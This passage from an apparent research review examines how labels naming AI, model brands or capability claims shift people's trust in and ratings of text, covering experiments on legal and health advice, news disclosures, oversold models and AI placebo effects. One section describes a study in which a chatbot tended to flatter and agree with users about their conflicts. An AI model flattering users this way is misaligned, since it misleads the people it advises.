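In a second study with 183 adults, Lim and Schmälzle tested whether people who dislike AI react more strongly to the labels, which should lower their ratings of AI messages the most relative to human-written tweets. The estimates showed the opposite pattern. Among people with a relatively favourable view of AI, labels raised ratings of the tweets by 0.34 and of the AI messages by 0.17, a relative gain of 0.17 for the tweets. Among people with a relatively unfavourable view, labels lowered ratings of the tweets by 0.20 and of the AI messages by 0.14, a relative loss of 0.06 for the tweets. Only the 0.34 increase was significant by itself. This pattern doesn't fit the finding, attributed to Schilke and Reimann, that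 a favourable view of AI softens the loss of trust. The two results may not be comparable, since Schilke and Reimann's is about a person who admits to using AI and Lim and Schmälzle's is about health warnings.

### Acting on legal advice

The label might matter more when a mistake would have serious consequences. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested this with legal advice in three experiments with 288 people in the United Kingdom. Lawyers and ChatGPT answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice. Half knew whether a lawyer or ChatGPT had written each piece.

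| Average confidence | Source hidden | Source known |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's advice | 7.23 | 7.42 |
| Lawyers' advice | 6.74 | 7.30 |

People were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers' advice when the source was hidden, but the difference was not significant when they knew the source. The gap narrowed because the lawyers' score was 0.56 higher in the group that knew the source. ChatGPT's score was also slightly higher in that group, so the AI label did not lower it. All the labels were true, so the experiment did not test how willing people would be to act on the same advice under the opposite label.

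The evidence that disclosure narrows the gap is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap was 0.49 points with the source hidden and 0.12 with it known, but the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if disclosure changes the gap as if it doesn't. In the second experiment, 78 new people rated the advice with the source hidden and also preferred ChatGPT's, but by only 0.26 points. If that were the gap without disclosure, disclosure would have narrowed it by just 0.14 points. There is much stronger evidence that people prefer ChatGPT's advice when the source is hidden.

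People in the hidden-source group still knew that some of the advice came from an AI, and they may have tried to guess which. In the third experiment, people could tell the two sources apart only slightly better than chance. They scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, according to the researchers' article in Stuff.

Nobody in these experiments had to act on the advice, and high confidence in the advice doesn't mean it was sound. When one question referred to a "Road Traffic Offenses law", ChatGPT repeated the name, while the lawyer worked out that the questioner probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984.

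### What readers look at

Readers may use a label as a shortcut instead of judging the content. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked eye movements to look for signs of this. Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers to health questions, some by professionals and some by GPT-4o. The researchers labelled each answer as human or AI work, sometimes falsely, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 5.

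The professionals' answers averaged 3.67 under the human label and 3.56 under the AI label. GPT-4o's averaged 3.92 and 3.78. The label effect was about 0.13, while the difference between the two sets of texts was about 0.23. The true source therefore had the larger effect, although the paper's discussion describes it as the smaller one. If every answer had been labelled correctly, GPT-4o's would still have averaged higher, by 3.78 to 3.67.

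Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 142 people for *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*. Participants trusted the model's answers more than the professionals', but trusted answers labelled human more than answers labelled AI. The type of question (general health, symptoms or treatment) made no significant difference.

The eye tracker in the 2026 experiment recorded fixations, the brief pauses when the eye rests on one spot. People fixated more on the label when the answer was labelled "human", and more on the answer itself when it was labelled "AI". Sun, Wu and colleagues suggest that the AI label made people examine the content more closely, whereas they could rely on the human label as a cue.

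That is plausible, but people can look at something longer for many reasons. Sun, Ma and colleagues say that frequent and long fixations typically indicate attention, engagement and trust. In the 2026 experiment, people looked more at answers labelled as AI, which they trusted less, but they also looked more at answers written by GPT-4o, which they trusted more. Extra fixations on a text therefore don't show whether a reader trusts it. The wording of the labels may also have affected how long people looked at the labels.

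Eye tracking shows that people noticed the label and that where they looked changed with it, but it can't show that looking at the label caused the higher ratings. Sun, Wu and colleagues describe gaze as a correlate of judgment rather than a causal explanation. The same limit applies to the earlier laboratory study, in which a program used gaze and bodily signals such as skin temperature to predict with 73% accuracy whether trust was high or low. Researchers could test more directly whether people use the label as a shortcut to save effort by varying how much time they have to read. If they do, the label's effect should grow when they have less time.

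### Why the results disagree

AI labels generally reduce trust in news experiments and in studies of authors who disclose their use of AI, but this summary fits the experiments on persuasion and legal advice poorly. The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Readers can think less of an author and still accept the argument, particularly if it rests on facts and logic, as Gallegos and colleagues say language models' messages often do.

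This can't explain everything, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked how accurate the messages were and found no significant effect of the label. Sample size may be part of the reason. Even with about 530 people under each label, the experiment would often miss an effect smaller than 0.17 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small penalty like the one in the news studies.

The wording of the label probably also matters. Gallegos and colleagues attributed the text to an "expert AI model", and the word "expert" may have offset some of the doubt that "AI" alone would raise. In one of the studies of headlines that Prajod and colleagues describe, the researchers attributed the penalty to readers' belief that "AI-generated" meant no human had supervised the work.

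Prajod and colleagues tested how the wording of an AI disclosure affects trust, using news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Some readers saw one line about the use of AI, and others saw a longer statement that listed what the AI had done, said that an editor had checked the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust in political articles hardly changed. For lifestyle articles, the average trust score, out of 15, was 9.94 without a statement, 10.16 with one line and 9.18 with the longer statement. Readers chose to subscribe to the fictional news outlet in 50%, 44% and 28% of decisions, respectively.

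The longer statement was meant to reassure readers but seems to have worried them, although about two-thirds said they preferred it. The experiment can't show which part of the statement was responsible. It gave more detail about the AI's role, and its invitation to report errors may have made readers expect some. The results are also uncertain because the analysis included only 34 people, after the researchers excluded six who had missed a statement. Everyone read the articles without a statement first, so tiredness or boredom could account for some of the later drop in subscriptions.

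Results also depend on what researchers compare the label with. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts reported neutral trust when they had to guess how much an AI was involved and positive trust when they were told, even if a model had written the whole abstract. Being asked to guess may have made them suspicious, in which case any definite answer would have eased that suspicion. The same AI label could still have lowered trust compared with a known human author.

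Readers' expectations of the source may explain these differences. In *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) directly changed people's expectations with introductory statements, in two experiments with 1,260 participants in total. People rated suggestions of equal quality more favourably when they expected more, and larger mismatches between expectation and quality distorted their ratings more. This suggests that an AI label will lower ratings only if readers expect less from an AI than from the alternative. They may expect less of an AI when it writes a letter to a friend, for example, but not when it explains planning law.

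Sun, Dillion and colleagues also report that people tended to adjust their ratings without being aware of it. If so, that is a reason not to rely on participants' own accounts of whether the source influenced them, such as those in Rae's study.

Whether the label's effect depends on topic or country is harder to assess. Wang and Huang found a stronger effect on evaluations of social and political news, but Prajod and colleagues found the drop in trust only for lifestyle articles, and Rae found no difference between news, health, travel and jokes. The experiment with large losses for authors comes from Japan and the one with a null result for persuasion comes from the United States, but they also differed in their texts, labels and questions. Testing whether nationality matters would require giving readers in both countries the same labelled texts and questions.

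## Labels that name a model or call it newer or stronger

Chatbot users know that an AI writes the answers, but they differ in which model they think they are using and how good they expect it to be. Those expectations may come from a test score, a launch announcement or a colleague's recommendation. Calling a model stronger raises people's opinion of it before they use it, and some of this effect seems to last through a short period of use. It is less clear whether such a label changes how people rate a single answer, because most experiments have asked people about the model as a whole or about their own performance with it.

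### Six models and a misleading introduction

Morabito and colleagues tested capability framing by giving each of 162 paid workers in the United States one of six models. Three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and three were Anthropic models that participants knew as Claude 3, Claude 3.5 and Claude 4. Within each family, the researchers paired every model with every name, including the wrong ones. This gave nine combinations per family and 18 in all, with nine people assigned to each combination.

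A web page introduced the model with a name, a release year, a knowledge cutoff date, and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of the other models in the family. A third of the participants read a true description of their model. The paper's "oversold" third read about a stronger model than the one they got, and its "undersold" third read about a weaker one.

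All participants then spent at least five minutes working with the model on each of three tasks. They tried to recreate a target picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of initials into funny phrases. The best result in each task earned $10. Participants rated the model before and after the session. The table shows the average ratings from before the session.

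| Description on the page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| True | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between oversold and undersold users was 0.66 of a standard deviation for intelligence and 0.43 for usefulness. Both were statistically significant.

Chance probably explains why underselling appears to hurt a model more than overselling helps it in the right-hand column. Before use, participants knew only the description. Two-thirds of the oversold group had read about the strongest model in the family and one-third about the middle one, while two-thirds of the undersold group had read about the weakest and one-third about the middle one. The group with true descriptions was split equally among the three, so its average should fall halfway between the other two,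 at about 5.13. The observed average of 5.33 is close enough to be consistent with that.

The same reasoning shows that the gap understates the effect of the description, because some people in both groups had read about the middle model:

0.67 = ⅔ × (rating of the strongest description − rating of the weakest)

A page about the strongest model thus raised perceived intelligence by about 1 point out of 7 compared with a page about the weakest.

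The paper is inconsistent about whether participants gave these first ratings before or after seeing the web page. The survey comes first in its description of the procedure, but its results present the ratings as reactions to the page. The survey probably came after the page, because otherwise the page could not have caused the gap in perceived intelligence, and chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in a thousand studies.

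### What changed with use

After the three tasks, users whose model had been undersold rated it higher than before, and users whose model had been oversold rated it lower. Users who had read a true description also rated their model slightly lower. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. The less accurate the description, the more people corrected their ratings. The description affected regular chatbot users no less than other people.

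The evidence that the gap lasted is weaker than the evidence that it existed at the start. The paper doesn't report the groups' average ratings after use or a test of whether the remaining gap could be due to chance. The link between the size of the mismatch and the size of the correction shows that the description lost influence, not that the gap lasted, because the two sizes would have been unrelated if the description had kept its full influence. The experiment took place in a single session, so it can't show how the gap develops over weeks of use.

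The descriptions also affected how people worked, mainly when they were inventing phrases. Oversold users sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together, as if they were asking for another try. Undersold users wrote fewer, longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrases undersold users submitted had a similarity of 0.17 to the model's own wording, compared with 0.32 for oversold users. The effect may have been strongest here because inventing phrases was the most open-ended task, but this task also always came last, so the effect may have grown with time instead.

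The quality of the finished work depended on the real model. GPT-5 scored each result from 1 to 5, and the researchers estimated the separate effects of the model and its description in the same analysis. Moving up one level in the real model raised the score by 0.44 of a standard deviation (p = 0.0006). Moving up one step in the description, from undersold to true or from true to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.276).

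The description may still have affected quality. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.4, and the upper end is nearly as large as the estimated effect of the real model. The scores were also noisy. When three people graded a sample of the work, the average correlation between pairs of graders was only 0.30. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the graders' average was also 0.30, but for work done with the GPT models it was only 0.18, too low to distinguish from zero.

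Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. They rely instead on the main results appearing on both rating scales. This offers some protection against false positives, but the same people filled in both scales in the same session, so a chance difference between the groups could easily show up in both.

### The claim about public leaderboards

The paper concludes that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, reflect managed expectations at least as much as they reflect the model. This conclusion rests mainly on regressions that predict how much each person's impression changed. The table shows the change in impression, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each item on the left.

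| Item | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence about doing the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Only the figures for quality were not statistically significant. But quality was measured by GPT-5's score, which is a weak guide to what people thought of the work. If people's own judgments of quality had a true correlation of 0.5 with their change of impression, and GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.3 with those judgments, the correlation in the data would be only about 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. With 162 people, that is hard to distinguish from the observed 0.11, but less consistent with the observed −0.01.

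The strong link with expectations is also less informative than it looks, because someone who has just said that the model exceeded expectations will probably go on to rate it higher than before. Morabito and colleagues point out that the two questions use different scales and are asked at different times, but both measure whether the user found the model better than expected. A user may also say that expectations were met because the work was good. The last task had the strongest link with the change in impression, perhaps because people remembered it best when they filled in the final survey.

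Supporting the words "at least as much" would require comparing how strongly the description and the real model each affected the final ratings. The paper doesn't report this comparison, though its design is well suited to it because it varied the two independently.

The results are also hard to apply to Arena, the leaderboard the paper names, because its visitors vote before they learn the models' names, although some may recognise a model from its style. Morabito and colleagues recommend that evaluators either hide the model's identity, as Arena already does, or measure users' expectations. The findings apply more directly to satisfaction surveys and to ratings people give inside a product they know by name.

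### Five stars, three stars

AI's energy use gave researchers another reason to describe the same model in different ways. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose one of two chatbots and use it to plan a week's holiday for two on a £2,000 budget. One chatbot had five stars for performance and the other had three. Both had the same invented name, and both used GPT-4o mini to write their answers.

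About half the participants saw only the stars, and 4.7% of them chose the three-star chatbot. The others also saw an energy label like those on European household appliances, with an F for the five-star chatbot and a B for the three-star one. In this group, 39.3% chose the three-star chatbot.

Klesel and Messer then compared two groups of people who had seen the energy label: the 105 who had chosen five stars and the 68 who had chosen three. Median satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6.00 in the five-star group and 5.33 in the three-star group. The median for accuracy and reliability was 5.33 in the five-star group and 5.00 in the three-star group. Both differences were significant. The two groups wrote a similar number of requests, of similar length.

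The paper calls this a placebo effect, meaning that people were less satisfied because they expected less. That may be right, but the experimenters assigned only the energy label at random, and participants chose their own chatbot. People who give up two stars to save energy may differ from those who don't. For example, they may be more critical of AI in general and would then have rated either chatbot lower. Limiting the comparison to people who saw the energy label doesn't solve this, because they still chose their own chatbot.

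A fairer test would compare everyone who saw the energy label with everyone who didn't, since chance alone separated these groups. The energy label moved about 35% of people from five stars to three. If having the three-star chatbot lowers satisfaction by 0.67 points, the whole group with energy labels should be less satisfied by about

0.35 × 0.67 ≈ 0.23 points

With 365 people, a difference this small would be hard to detect, and the comparison would be valid only if the energy label didn't affect satisfaction in any other way. Assigning people to a chatbot at random would be simpler, but it still wouldn't show whether the stars or the energy rating mattered, because the three-star chatbot was also the "green" one. Klesel and Messer acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

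### Placebo effects of AI

Researchers who study how people use computers have run placebo experiments in which they tell people that an AI is helping them when no AI is present, so any benefit must come from the belief. These experiments rarely involve judging a text, but they show whether an expectation lasts once people have first-hand experience.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble 20 words. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, and another that it would do so based on their stress, read from a webcam. A third group expected no adjustment. All three groups got the same words. The researchers analyzed data from 255 people after excluding many who misunderstood the instructions or solved too few puzzles.

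People who believed that the imaginary AI was reacting to their mistakes expected to do better than the group without an AI, and afterwards they also thought they had done better. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. On a 7-point scale, average ratings of their own performance fell from 4.12 before the puzzles to 2.93 after them, and the drop appears to have been about equal in all three groups. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the webcam AI, and this time the story raised their ratings of their own performance. The number of errors did not differ significantly in either experiment.

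In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), describing an AI as harmful rather than helpful made no clear difference to how well people thought they performed with it. The study told some participants that the AI had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress, and told others that it had improved performance and lowered stress. The 64 people in the analysis had to recognise letters that flashed on a screen, once with the supposed AI switched on and once with it off. On average, they estimated that they would get, or had got, 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. They were also slightly faster with the AI "on" (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%).

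The subtitle says that the placebo effect is robust to negative descriptions, which is a strong claim for groups of 31 and 33 people. Only 27 of the 64 fully believed in the AI, and the estimated effect of the description on overall ratings was in the expected direction. A second study, in which 90 people all read the negative description, suggests that it does have some influence. Half of them could continue only after answering questions about it correctly. On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers mean expecting to do better with the AI, this half averaged 4.59 and the others 5.11. When asked how many letters they would get right, the people who had passed the check expected no benefit from the AI. Part of the apparent robustness therefore probably comes from people who hadn't taken in the description.

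When a device is familiar, an AI label seems to affect only people's expectations. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They believed that an AI was predicting their movements in one round and reading signals from their body in another. On a 7-point scale, they rated expected performance at 3.61 with the plain mouse and about 5.6 with either AI. Their speed, accuracy and reported effort hardly differed between rounds.

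The ease-of-use ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, are harder to interpret. The plain mouse scored 83.2, the predictive AI 82.7 and the body-reading AI 73.3. The difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another that suited the data better. If the drop is real, the most elaborate promise may have left the students disappointed, but they also had to keep one hand on a fake sensor, which is awkward. In interviews, many called the mouse with the predictive AI smoother or faster, and nobody suspected a deception. With only 28 people, the researchers could reliably detect medium-sized effects but not small ones.

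Someone using a mouse can feel at once whether it works well, but someone reading an answer about tax law gets no such feedback. Expectations might therefore matter more and last longer when people rate text, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Brand names and promises of safety

The names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry reputations even among people who have never used the products. In the survey *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it placed it among their three most trusted AI services. The figure for Gemini was 60%. Among people who ranked both services in a pair, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT and 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. People choose which services to use, so a survey can't separate the effect of a name from the quality of the product or the kind of person it attracts.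 *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), which surveyed users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China, has the same limitation.

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, deliberately left the models' names visible when 24 engineering students compared answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini to ten questions about digital circuits. On seven of the questions, no model matched the official solution, yet the students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgments. GPT's answers got the most votes, although Gemini's agreed better with the official solutions.

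Brand loyalty might explain GPT's lead, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The students chose which two models to compare, so a popular model had more chances to win votes. No group saw the answers without names or with the names swapped. The high share of wrong judgments may also have nothing to do with names, since the questions were hard and the explanations looked convincing.

Researchers have swapped the brand names on answers judged by language models, as in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), but no one seems to have published a similar experiment with human raters. Morabito and colleagues come closest, but they swapped names only within a model family, so nobody used a Claude model labeled GPT.

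Companies also advertise their models as safe or "aligned", meaning that they behave as people intend. None of the experiments described here told people that a model was "safer" or "aligned", and a controlled test of such labels may not exist yet. In related work, Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported in 2023 that shaping people's beliefs about an AI beforehand can make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. In 2026, Pfeuffer studied how trustworthiness labels affect people's views of AI products.

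In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. The chatbot tended to flatter them and agree with them. Participants saw either no label, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it tended to flatter, or a warning about the effects of such flattery.

The plain notice made no detectable difference. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 of a standard deviation, and trust in its performance by 0.11. The warning about effects also lowered the perceived quality of the answers by 0.14. Before the study, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, so several of these results are statistically significant but very small. People felt just as well understood with either warning, and the labels had little effect on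 how far the chatbot's advice influenced them. A "safe" label might likewise change what people say about a model more than whether they follow its advice, but praise and warnings don't necessarily have equal and opposite effects.

### When a new model disappoints

High expectations can also work against a model. In a theory that the marketing researcher Richard Oliver published in 1980, known as expectation-disconfirmation theory, satisfaction depends on what people expected and on how far their experience exceeded it or fell short. A simple version is

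satisfaction = a × expectation + b × (experience − expectation)

Here a is the direct pull of the expectation and b is the strength of the surprise or disappointment. Rearranging gives

satisfaction = b × experience + (a − b) × expectation

Praising a product beforehand raises the final rating if a is larger than b (assimilation) and lowers it if b is larger (contrast). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, for example, raising the expectation by 1 point raises the final rating by 0.2. This advantage shrinks with experience but doesn't vanish, as Morabito and colleagues report for their oversold users. They read the theory as predicting that experience will erase the effect of the description, so they treat their result as a departure from it. In this version of the theory, the effect disappears only if a and b are equal.

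Whether high expectations raise or lower ratings can depend on how good the product is. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and colleagues, who showed people positive, neutral or negative reviews before they played a video game. Positive reviews raised the ratings of games that lived up to them but lowered the ratings of unenjoyable games.

Morabito and colleagues advise companies to describe their models honestly, because overselling could reduce satisfaction later. Their results only partly support this. Oversold users did lower their ratings, but they reportedly still finished with a better impression than undersold users. Overselling would backfire only if users' disappointment kept growing after the first session.

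The release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 shows how hard it is to identify a contrast effect outside an experiment. Expectations were high. By the day before, *Predicted Model Performance* (2025), from the prediction website Recall, had 5.65 million forecasts from about 106,000 users comparing GPT-5 with 50 other models, and 73.1% of the forecasts favoured GPT-5. After the release, many users complained. The data company Surge AI reported that some found GPT-5 stiff and robotic compared with the older GPT-4o.

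Disappointed expectations might explain this, but users had other reasons to complain. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day, and Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described its loss as the biggest single complaint. OpenAI also said, in an announcement Willison reproduced, that the program that chooses a model for each request had broken for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

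The name "GPT-5" could refer to one of the best models available or one of the worst, sometimes within a single conversation, as the researcher Ethan Mollick pointed out in a post quoted by Willison (2025). In one independent ranking, GPT-5 came first at its highest setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. Two people who rated "GPT-5" differently may therefore have been rating different models.

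Later that month, an anonymous developer opened a website where anyone could compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 without seeing their names. Over several rounds, visitors voted for the better of two answers to the same request, and then learned which model they had preferred. According to the developer, quoted in the newsletter First AI Movers, both models had instructions to write short answers without formatting because voters could otherwise tell them apart too easily. The early results that people posted on social media were split, with a slight majority for one model, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*.

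This near-even split isn't directly comparable to the 73.1% of forecasts for GPT-5, so the difference may not be due to hype. The forecasts covered 50 rival models and nine skills, from writing code to avoiding long dashes, while the votes compared two models on short, plain answers. The people who posted their results were also self-selected. The instructions made the vote fairer in one respect, but they removed some of the style differences that users had been arguing about.

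Surge AI ran a more controlled comparison of the two models. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations without knowing which model they were using. Neither comparison can show how much the name "GPT-5" changes people's preferences, because nobody judged the answers with the names visible.

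## Raters who are told nothing and guess the source

Raters who see no source label may infer the source from the text's wording or layout, or suspect that most writers now use ChatGPT. That belief may change their ratings, as a label might. Its effect is harder to measure than a label's because researchers can't assign raters' guesses at random, as they can labels.

### What people assume when nobody mentions AI

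Many people don't seem to think about AI until someone brings it up. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to rate the sender. They told one group that the sender had written it alone, a second that an AI had generated it, and a third that either was possible. They told the fourth group nothing about AI.

People who knew an AI had generated the email thought less of the sender. Those who were told nothing about AI rated the sender almost exactly as if they knew a person had written every word. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages themselves in the previous two weeks.

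The third group's ratings give a rough measure of suspicion. Zhu and Molnar assume that an unsure reader averages the other two impressions, weighted by how likely each source seems. Rearranging their formula gives

probability of AI = (rating if human − rating if unsure) / (rating if human − rating if AI)

Suppose readers give senders an average rating of 5.0 when they know the sender wrote the email, 4.0 when they know an AI wrote it, and 4.8 when they are unsure. The unsure readers are rating as if there were a 20% chance that an AI wrote it. This calculation doesn't hold if readers also dislike the uncertainty. Zhu and Molnar judged that people in the experiment were still too generous to senders who might have used AI.

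Raters were even less suspicious in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), an experiment on moral reasoning. They rated moral judgments by humans and by a language model without being told that any came from a machine, and they rated the model's higher. When the researchers then asked who had written the passages, only seven people, or 2.5%, suspected an AI, so leaving out the label had much the same effect as labeling the passages "human".

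What raters assume about the source by default depends on the setting. Visitors to Arena know that both answers come from language models, so they can guess only which models wrote them. Participants who know that a study is about AI writing are likely to wonder whether each text was written by AI.

### Paying for a fact-check

In *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, Buchanan and Hickman (2023) attached money to the decision to trust a text, whereas people can usually call a text trustworthy at no cost. They planned to recruit 450 people. Of these, 150 would read ChatGPT's writing and 150 a person's, with a true label such as "The following paragraph was written by a human." The rest, about 75 for each kind of writing, would see no label and guess the author. Participants could trust the text, reject it or pay for a fact-check.

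On the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan explained that participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether a paragraph contained errors, but could buy a fact-check that guaranteed them a smaller bonus. In a hypothetical case where a correct judgment paid $1, a wrong one paid nothing, and a fact-check guaranteed 80 cents, participants would earn the most on average by buying the check whenever they were less than 80% sure of their own judgment. Buying a check therefore shows that a reader is unsure, not that they believe the text is wrong.

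Participants who weren't told the source tended to trust text they believed a person had written more than text they attributed to ChatGPT. Those who were told were equally sceptical of both sources and bought more fact-checks overall. In *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2024), Buchanan concluded that people read differently when they have to think about the source from the start. She suspects that even being told a person wrote the paragraph made some readers wary.

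The rise in fact-checking is the firmest result, because readers were randomly assigned to see a label or not. But the study compared people who were told the source with people who had to guess it, so it doesn't show what happens when nobody raises the question. Readers were equally sceptical of the two labelled sources, but the labels may still have had different effects, because every label was true and the texts themselves may have differed. People who believed a text was human-written trusted it more, but they may have trusted it for other reasons and then concluded that a person wrote it.

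### Guessing who wrote an abstract

Experience with language models doesn't necessarily make people good at guessing the source of a text. *LLM or Human?* tested 69 readers with a background in machine learning, all of whom had used such models. The researchers took paper abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had a small version of Llama 3.1 either edit each one or write a new one from the full paper. The table shows the readers' guesses when they weren't told the source.

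| Who wrote the abstract | Guessed "model" | Guessed "person" | Guessed "person, edited by model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Person, edited by model | 4 | 11 | 18 |

Raters guessed the source of the abstracts correctly in 35 of 98 cases (36%), when random guessing would give about 33%. They attributed 20 of the model's 33 abstracts to a person alone, but only 14 of the 32 that a person had written. They suspected at least some AI involvement in 53 cases but thought a model had written the whole abstract in only ten. Readers of medical answers have also guessed the source at chance level.

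Guessing also changed what readers paid attention to. The researchers call the guessers "authenticity detectives" because they searched for odd phrases and other signs of a machine. One reader attributed a model's abstract to "a well educated researcher", and another blamed a model for a person's needlessly complicated phrases. Readers who knew the source wrote more about whether the abstract reported concrete results. When they compared all three versions, they chose the edited one 55% of the time, while the guessers had no clear favourite.

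The ratings hardly support the researchers' claim that readers preferred abstracts they believed a person had written. On a scale from −2 to 2, those abstracts averaged 0.78 for conciseness, against 0.56 for the ones readers attributed to a model. For trust, the abstracts attributed to a model scored higher, at 0.44 against 0.32. The researchers tested whether each average differed from zero, which doesn't show whether the averages differ from each other. With only ten abstracts in the "model" group, a real difference would also be hard to detect.

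### Advice that looks like AI and still wins

Raters can recognise a text as AI-written and still prefer it. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, along with the top-rated comment and another highly rated comment on each. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered the same posts. The researchers recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors. Each person rated and ranked four unlabelled answers to each of two posts. At the end, they went back over the answers and marked those they thought an AI had written.

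In a study by Kumar and colleagues, raters marked the models' answers as AI-written far more often than the human comments, though they also marked about one in five of the human comments that way. Yet they ranked both models above even the top-rated human comments. The models' lead grew when raters were asked which advice would do the most good over several months.

The models might have won by more if nobody had suspected them, so this doesn't show that suspicion is harmless. They may also have won partly because their answers were longer. In a subset of 25 posts, GPT-4o's answers averaged 191 words and the top comments averaged 113. Some raters may not have thought about AI until the last question, although the researchers had told them their judgments would help design "advice-giving tools".

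In a second study, 49 people judged revised versions of the advice. A language model, told to make minimal edits and given no feedback from the first study's raters, lengthened the top Reddit comments from an average of 113 words to 317. Raters ranked these versions best overall and marked them as AI less often than revised GPT-4o answers, which they marked as AI about a quarter of the time. Their guesses therefore didn't depend only on how much of the text a model wrote.

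Kumar and colleagues included GPT-4o because many users asked for its return after GPT-5 came out. The raters scored it slightly higher than GPT-5 on five of the six questions, and worse only on its tendency to please. They also marked it as AI more often. Kumar and colleagues present this as a win for GPT-4o in their summary, but the two models' rankings did not differ significantly. Since the raters didn't see the models' names, disappointment with something called "GPT-5" can't explain its slightly lower scores. The result covers only single replies about self-discipline, so it is weak evidence of which model people would prefer for other work.

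### Accusations in book reviews

Outside experiments, readers sometimes blame AI when they think a text is bad. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examines 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that an AI had written the book. It flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), though two of these contained no such accusation. The flagged share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category.

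Reviewers who made these accusations also complained more than other critical reviewers about shallow content, by 0.90 of a standard deviation, and about poor presentation, by 0.78. Two of the accusations were about books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so those reviewers can't have detected its writing. They probably disliked the prose and then blamed ChatGPT because it was a familiar explanation.

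Reviewers seem more likely to blame AI for shallow content when the book is about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, Dibia found that 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about history, gardening or self-help. But books about AI may also contain more AI writing. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers, which fits this possibility. Some gardening reviewers had concrete evidence, such as generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist.

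People can disagree about which signs suggest AI. Several reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, while frequent users of language models in a study that Dibia cites took flawless grammar as one. Those users identified AI articles accurately, so some guesses reflect real knowledge.

The sample includes only critical reviews, so it can't show how many readers suspected AI and liked the book anyway. The book with the most accusations had an average rating of 4.1 stars, although half of the critical reviews in the sample called it AI-written.

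### Does the guess change the rating, or the rating the guess?

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed participants press releases attributed to invented freelance writers. Participants who suspected a writer of using AI rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the writer. The researchers conclude that the suspicion lowered the ratings. The book reviews suggest that a low opinion of a text can also lead readers to suspect AI.

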